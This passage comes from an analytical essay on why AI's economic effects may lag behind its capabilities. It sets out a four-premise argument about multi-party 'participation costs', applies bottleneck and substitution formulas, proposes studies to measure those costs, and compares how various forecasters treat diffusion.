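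Individual tasks are just as hard to interpret. In the data that Bick and colleagues collected, nobody used AI to arrange the delivery of goods or services. This could be chance, because some tasks in the data have as few as 20 observations, and if the true rate were 10%, a sample of 20 would contain no users about 12% of the time. AI was used by 54.8% of workers who collaborate with others on design specifications for that task. Of those who obtain formal documents or authorisation, 45.5% used AI to do so, compared with a predicted 9.3%, even though authorisation by definition depends on somebody else.

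The likely explanation is that AI helps one person with their own part of a shared job. An engineer can draft a specification with a chatbot and then argue about it with colleagues as before. The survey counts this as using AI for the task, just as it would if the engineer's AI agent settled the specification with the colleagues' agents.

None of these results separates uses that a firm could adopt alone from uses that needed its customers, suppliers or competitors to join. The basic questions in Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) are how many firms use AI and for what, and how many workers use it and how. To measure participation costs, researchers would also have to ask who else needed to take part.

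### Two studies that could measure them

American medicine is about to provide a natural experiment, because some insurers will probably start accepting electronic requests for prior authorisation by the January 2027 deadline and others months later. Two clinics might have the same record software and an AI tool that can prepare these requests, but the insurers that accept them might cover 80% of patients at the first clinic and 20% at the second. If clinics like the first take up the tool much faster, that is evidence that insurers' delay in accepting electronic requests was holding the others back.

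Clinics with well-prepared insurers might also be richer or better run. Researchers could check by comparing how quickly these clinics and others adopt AI for writing up patients' notes, which doesn't depend on insurers. If the clinics with well-prepared insurers are ahead there too, something other than their connections to insurers probably explains part of the gap.

An experiment could measure the costs more directly. Researchers would recruit groups of eight workshops, offer each group a joint purchase of plywood, and assign the groups at random to four versions of the offer:

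| | Price depends on all eight joining | Price guaranteed, whoever else joins |
|---|---|---|
| Owner fills in a form | Today's situation | Removes the dependence on others |
| AI drafts the entry from the owner's records | Removes most of the typing | Removes both |

Comparing cells down a column shows the effect of cheaper data entry, while comparing them across a row shows how much the other seven matter, because the guarantee lets each owner decide without depending on the others. Owners who still refuse in the bottom-right cell either don't want the plywood or dislike sharing their records and giving up control. The researchers could then offer those owners randomly chosen payments to join. The amount at which half accept would measure their remaining reluctance in pounds.

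The study would not need to be very large. In the earlier calculation, raising each owner's chance of replying from 80% to 90% increased the share of complete groups from 17% to 43%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need about 45 groups for each version, or 1,440 workshops in all. Recruiting them could be difficult, and the owners most worried about disclosure would be the least likely to sign up, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much disclosure deters people.

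## The argument that participation costs delay transformative AI, premise by premise

Several writers expect AI's effects on the economy to arrive well after the technology is capable of producing them. Participation costs could explain part of that delay. Set out as an argument, the explanation has four premises:

1. Much of the value of transformative AI lies in activities that several independent people or organisations have to join.
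2. AI cannot supply that participation itself.
3. Participation therefore spreads at the speed at which institutions change.
4. There is no quick way round the parties who have not joined.

The conclusion is that transformative deployment will come years after AI becomes capable of it.

This is a reconstruction, and no author cited here defends all four premises in this form. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue for the second premise, that better AI will not overcome the barriers to diffusion, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues hold the third, since they expect human and organisational change to set the pace. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, supports the third and fourth, because he expects the large parts of the economy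 that governments run or subsidise to be slow to adopt AI or use it well. None of these writers clearly defends the first premise or estimates how much of AI's value depends on several parties joining.

### When AI can do a job and when people use it for the job

People often use "AI timelines" for both capability timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will be able to do something, and deployment timelines, which are forecasts of when people will use it widely enough to matter. The shared name makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

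The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts AI capabilities. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both milestones could arrive while most offices still work as they do now.

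In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive gave separate timelines for the technology and its revenue. He guessed that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to two years away. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long. The gap matters to him because Anthropic has to reserve computing capacity a year or two ahead. If he committed to buying $1 trillion of capacity a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

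Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* team, also forecasts AI's capability and its adoption separately. According to commenters on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs will exist by 2027, and an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. One commenter combined his forecasts into a 1-in-16 chance that AI will have replaced half of knowledge jobs by 2030.

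The gap between capability and deployment doesn't measure participation costs alone, because other delays run at the same time. Suppose AI can do a job in 2028. Firms then need three years to retrain staff and change their routines, and their suppliers need five years to agree on a common system. If both start at once, deployment comes in 2033. If the suppliers had agreed immediately, deployment would still not have come until 2031, so participation costs account for only two of the five years. If firms could not begin retraining until the suppliers had agreed, deployment would come in 2036, and participation costs would account for five of the eight years.

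### How much of the value needs several parties

The first premise is about gains that appear only when several parties change what they do together, as with the joint plywood order. The fact that every sale has a buyer and a seller doesn't make the premise true, since a furniture workshop can automate its cutting and go on selling tables as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor give one reason to think such gains matter. They argue that in fields such as legal services and scientific research, competition is so strong that AI's productivity gains feed an arms race instead of benefiting society. If two opposing law firms can each produce ten times as many documents, both clients may pay for more paperwork and neither is more likely to win. For faster work to make the lawsuit cheaper, the two sides, and probably the court, would have to agree to new limits.

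The best reply is that the most important uses of AI may need very few outsiders to take part. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's response to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that most of its case rests on three adopters: the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories are lightly regulated and know how to use AI, and little stops them from using a new model to help build the next one.

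There is now some evidence for this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who cite these figures, calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That speed-up required only one company to adopt the technology. The laboratories depend on others for chips and data centres, but they can buy these under ordinary contracts.

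Kapoor and colleagues are less sure that AI can take over research. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. But their doubt is about capability, so it doesn't support the first premise. If AI can do the research, a laboratory can benefit without anyone else's participation.

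The first premise is also much weaker for AI's dangers than for its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits may speed up its risks, because damage to one essential part of a system can be very harmful. His examples are a criminal using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attacker doesn't need the target's participation. A country could therefore face some of the risks of very capable AI years before AI changed its rate of economic growth.

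The remaining, narrower premise is that much of AI's benefit to the wider economy requires several parties to take part. How much this would slow the economy depends on the share of work those parties delay.

### What a slow share does to the total

Suppose a share s of all work keeps its old speed because the necessary parties haven't joined, and AI makes the rest ten times faster. Work that used to take one year now takes s + (1 − s)/10 years, so the total speeds up by a factor of

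1 / (s + (1 − s)/10)

If AI does its part of a job ten times faster and a tenth of the work stays at the old speed, the whole job is done 5.3 times faster. The figure falls to 2.7 if three-tenths of the work stays at the old speed, and to 1.8 if half does. Even if AI did its part instantly, the three figures would be only 10, 3.3 and 2. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Amodei referred to it in describing the remaining obstacles to automating Anthropic's own work.

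Past a certain point, better AI helps less than getting more parties to join. If 30% of the work stays slow and AI does the rest ten times faster, the work as a whole goes 2.7 times faster. Raising AI's speedup from ten times to a hundred increases the overall speedup to 3.3 times. Keeping AI's speedup at ten times and getting enough parties to join to cut the slow share to 20% increases it to 3.6 times.

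Whether this blocks transformation depends on how much growth counts as transformative. An economy that grows 20% a year for ten years becomes 6.2 times as large. If all of that growth had to come from AI working at ten times the old speed, a slow share of 7% would prevent it. Growth of 4% a year, which economists and other experts forecast if AI progresses rapidly, would make the economy about 1.5 times as large in ten years. Under the same assumption, the slow share would have to reach 64% to prevent that. Participation costs could therefore easily prevent explosive growth while still allowing growth at twice the current rate.

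#### When people can work around the slow part

The formula assumes that fast work can never replace slow work. In practice, the eight workshops could have an agent search for cheap offcuts, or redesign a table to use less plywood, and skip the joint order. Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they always use the two in fixed proportions. With substitution, and if people are free to move their time to wherever it is most useful, the total speeds up by

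[s + (1 − s) × 10^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 1 this formula breaks down, and the speed-up is 10^(1 − s) instead.

| Share of work that stays slow | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

If σ is below 1, the total speedup still has a limit, however fast AI becomes. With σ = 0.5 and 30% of the work slow, that limit is about 11 times. There is no limit if σ is 1 or more.

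An elasticity of substitution below 1 also shifts spending toward the slow work. In the same case, once AI has made the fast work ten times cheaper, the slow work rises from 30% of spending to 58%. Economists call this pattern cost disease: the sectors that improve least take up a growing share of the economy, so gains elsewhere add less to overall growth. It is Cowen's first reason to expect slow growth.

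Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, thinks most production has low substitution of this kind and calls the parts that cannot keep up "weak links". He likes to point out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, reports their calculation that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its economy.

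The weak-links argument doesn't establish how long the delay will be. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy with weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, and their results vary enormously with the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports from the model that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. But in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

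A weak link in these models is any task that AI has not yet automated. The task might be slow because a robot can't do it, because the law forbids automating it, or because it depends on replies from other firms. The participation argument is a claim about why some links stay weak, and the models do not test that claim.

### Whether a capable enough AI could bring the others in

Patel rejects the idea that slow diffusion explains why AI has not had larger effects, calling it "cope for missing capabilities" (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, 2025). He compares AI with a new employee. Firms hire people all the time, although good applicants are hard to tell from bad ones and new staff take months to become useful. An AI as able as a person could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy one that had proved itself. Such an AI should be easier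 to bring into a firm than a person, so Patel concludes that if firms aren't doing so, AI must not be good enough yet. He also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to fit into an economy straight away.

A serious objection to the second premise is that an AI working like a remote employee could use email, telephones and websites, so other organisations would not have to build anything for it. A workshop owner who refused to fill in a form could answer a call instead. He would avoid most of the costs of learning, data entry and integration.

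Amodei agreed with Patel that current models fell short but insisted that diffusion also caused delay. His evidence was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which a developer can set up very easily. Large companies adopt it much faster than they usually adopt new technology, yet still many months later than start-ups do. It has to pass legal, security and compliance checks, and executives have to justify the spending and explain the plan to managers two levels below them. This is good evidence that limited capability is not the only thing slowing adoption. But each company could decide alone, so it is not evidence about delays that arise when independent parties all have to participate.

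Patel's comparison also works less well when the task is to get other organisations to agree. IBM and Maersk had many capable employees, but they could not persuade the whole shipping industry to use TradeLens. An AI organising the plywood order would have to wait for eight replies, just as a human buyer would. If each owner takes three days to answer on average, and the waits vary at random with an exponential distribution, the last answer arrives after about eight days. Using an agent to write the emails in a minute instead of a morning would barely shorten the process.

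The wait would almost vanish if every owner had an agent with authority to agree to a deal. But the owners would first have to give their agents that authority, along with their order books and price limits. Businesses may also refuse to deal with an AI when they would deal with a person. Amazon, for example, blocks some shopping agents.

So the second premise is doubtful where other parties are willing but busy, and fairly strong where they have a reason to refuse. Even then, a capable AI might offer better terms, find a different partner or give the reluctant party a share of the gain. Patel was also writing about the models of December 2025. If he is right, the more capable models since then should gradually lead to multi-party uses, even where institutions have stayed the same.

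### How fast institutions have to move

The third premise draws on a long record of technologies spreading slowly. Rinehart (2026), in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, compares AI with the tractor, which spread through the American Wheat Belt in the late 1910s but took about two more decades to reach the Corn Belt. Early tractors suited only a few kinds of work, and the affordable, versatile Farmall was important to their spread into the Corn Belt. Rinehart thinks that AI's effects likewise depend on whether firms can reorganise around it, and that many are not ready. Managers in the business surveys he collected complained of scattered, low-quality data and difficulty measuring results.

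But a farmer could buy a tractor without his neighbours' agreement, and a firm can clean its own data without asking anyone. So a long delay in either case is not evidence of participation costs, just as it was not for electric motors in factories.

The AI Futures Project disputes the premise, arguing that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious ones, will determine the speed. Hospitals needed long meetings, large contracts and staff training to adopt the prediction tools of the 2010s, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. The group also thinks superintelligent AI could help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

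A doctor can consult a chatbot without anyone else adopting it, however, so the example shows how quickly single-party uses can spread. The more organisations that have to join, the more the slower adopters matter. Suppose eight organisations will each adopt a system at a random time in the next ten years. Customers will wait an average of 1.1 years if any one of them can do the job alone, 6.7 years if six are needed and 8.9 years if all eight are.

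Regulators and competitors can bring the later dates forward. A regulator can set a deadline, as Brazil's central bank did for Pix, although the deadline may still be years away. American insurers had about three years between the rule on electronic prior authorisation and its main deadline. A strong competitor can also make firms move sooner, because if one group of firms links up and cuts its prices, the others have to follow or lose customers.

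Adoption also becomes easier as it spreads. In The Diff's *Technological Progress is a Stack of S-Curves*, each new way of working follows a J-curve, with a loss before any gain, and the willingness of people, institutions and investors to bear that loss limits the speed of growth. But the loss shrinks as the new way becomes normal. Sending someone a spreadsheet was once unusual, and today few people need to explain why they are doing it. If the same happens with AI agents, the tenth group of workshops to buy plywood together will find it much easier than the first did, and a forecast based on the first group will underestimate how fast the practice spreads.

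### Going round the parties who have not joined

A firm that cannot get its partners to cooperate could replace them. For example, a founder could open eight furniture workshops and have a single AI system order plywood for all of them. The automation would then involve one party instead of several, and nobody would have to disclose a price limit to a competitor.

AI may make such firms easier to build and run. Patel argued in a January 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, that people underrate the collective advantages of AI workers, which companies can copy, merge and use in any number. Large human organisations struggle to pass on what their best people know, while a firm of AI workers could in principle give every worker the same knowledge.

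The bottleneck formula shows how much such a firm might gain. If its rivals do 30% of their work at the old speed because it involves outsiders, they work 2.7 times as fast as before. A firm that brings two-thirds of that slow work in-house does only 10% of its work at the old speed and works 5.3 times as fast as before, about twice the speed of its rivals.

A firm that starts with 0.1% of a market would still need time to grow, because it has to become 500 times as large to reach half of it. That takes nine years if it doubles each year, just under six if it triples and 2.7 if it grows tenfold. Amodei hopes that AI companies can grow by three to ten times a year even once their revenue is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which he says no company has ever done. A firm that has to build workshops or hospitals would probably grow far more slowly. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry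 poses more barriers, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories, but doesn't consider them insurmountable.

Some parties are also impossible to buy. A new drug company can own its laboratories, factories and sales force, but not the regulator that approves its drugs. In Cowen's example, AI produces ten times as many good ideas for medicines, but the rate of approval still limits how many reach patients. New firms also find it hard to displace public bodies and subsidised institutions. Cowen expects such organisations to be slow, and suggests that AI enthusiasts sit through a university faculty senate meeting to see why.

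Two effects of AI are in tension here. If agents make it very cheap to deal with other businesses, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, there is less reason to put every step under one owner. Founders would mainly want to do so where partners refuse to cooperate, since agents could handle dealings with partners who are merely slow and disorganised. The fourth premise is therefore weakest in ordinary commercial markets, where a newcomer can enter freely and either own every step or deal with partners through agents, and strongest where a licence, a public budget or a monopoly protects the party that will not join.

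### How forecasters treat diffusion

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects allow for slow diffusion in some way, but few say what causes it.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. An economy that grows at 2.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% larger after 30 years. He is optimistic about the technology and expects it to spread faster than electricity did. He gives several reasons for slow growth besides cost disease. One is the O-ring model, in which the weakest performer sets the productivity of the whole group. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. He expects humans soon to be the weakest performers wherever they work alongside AI, so most of the extra intelligence will go to waste. He also lists slow adopters, workers who hate AI and a shortage of energy as bottlenecks. He does not distinguish obstacles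 that one firm can remove from those that many firms must act together to remove.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. They give no dated scenarios because they think political and institutional choices will shape the outcome. They come closer than any of the other forecasters to naming participation as a cause of delay when they remark that adapting to AI often requires collective action. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI reaches recursive self-improvement, building better versions of itself.

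In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that analysis should start with bottlenecks. If clinical trials hold back new medicines, for example, the next question is whether trials could be faster. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck and with people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Their new research organisation, STABL, plans to study how fast AI spreads and what limits it, which could eventually supply the missing measurements.

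The AI 2027 team focuses mostly on AI capability. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Diffusion also affects one of the team's methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, propose AI companies' revenue as one of two new ways to estimate when AI will be able to replace human programmers. If participation costs hold revenue down, this method will give too late a date. The error is probably small for coding tools, which a company can buy and use alone, but it would be larger for a capability that buyers could use only if their suppliers adopted it too.

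Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has built a model called GATE that simulates the economic effects of automation. It links the computing power available for AI to the share of tasks that AI can do, and then to economic growth. The model includes adjustment costs, which are the costs of investing quickly, so the economy cannot change immediately. But a firm could face these costs without any partners.

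In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, Karger and colleagues left diffusion to each respondent's judgement. An economist could have lowered her growth forecast by the same amount whether she was worried about participation costs or regulation, and the published numbers would be identical.

| Forecast | What it dates or measures | How diffusion enters | Participation as a separate factor |
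|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | Half a point of extra growth a year | A list of bottlenecks | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects over decades | Change in people, organisations and laws | Named but not measured |
| Jones and Tonetti | Growth under several speeds of automation | Tasks not yet automated hold back the rest | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | Capability milestones, mostly in 2027 | Outside the definitions | No |
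| Epoch AI's GATE | Growth as computing power increases | Costs of adjusting investment | No |
| Karger and colleagues | Growth and employment in 2030 and 2050 | Each respondent's own judgement | Only if a respondent thought of it |

A forecaster could add participation to a growth forecast without much new theory. Each kind of work would get two dates, one for when AI can do it and one for when enough parties have joined, and automation would begin at the later date. The second date would not matter for single-party work. For other work, the forecaster would need to estimate the critical mass and how quickly each side joins. The forecaster could then calculate growth with and without the second dates, and the difference between the two paths would be the delay that participation costs cause.
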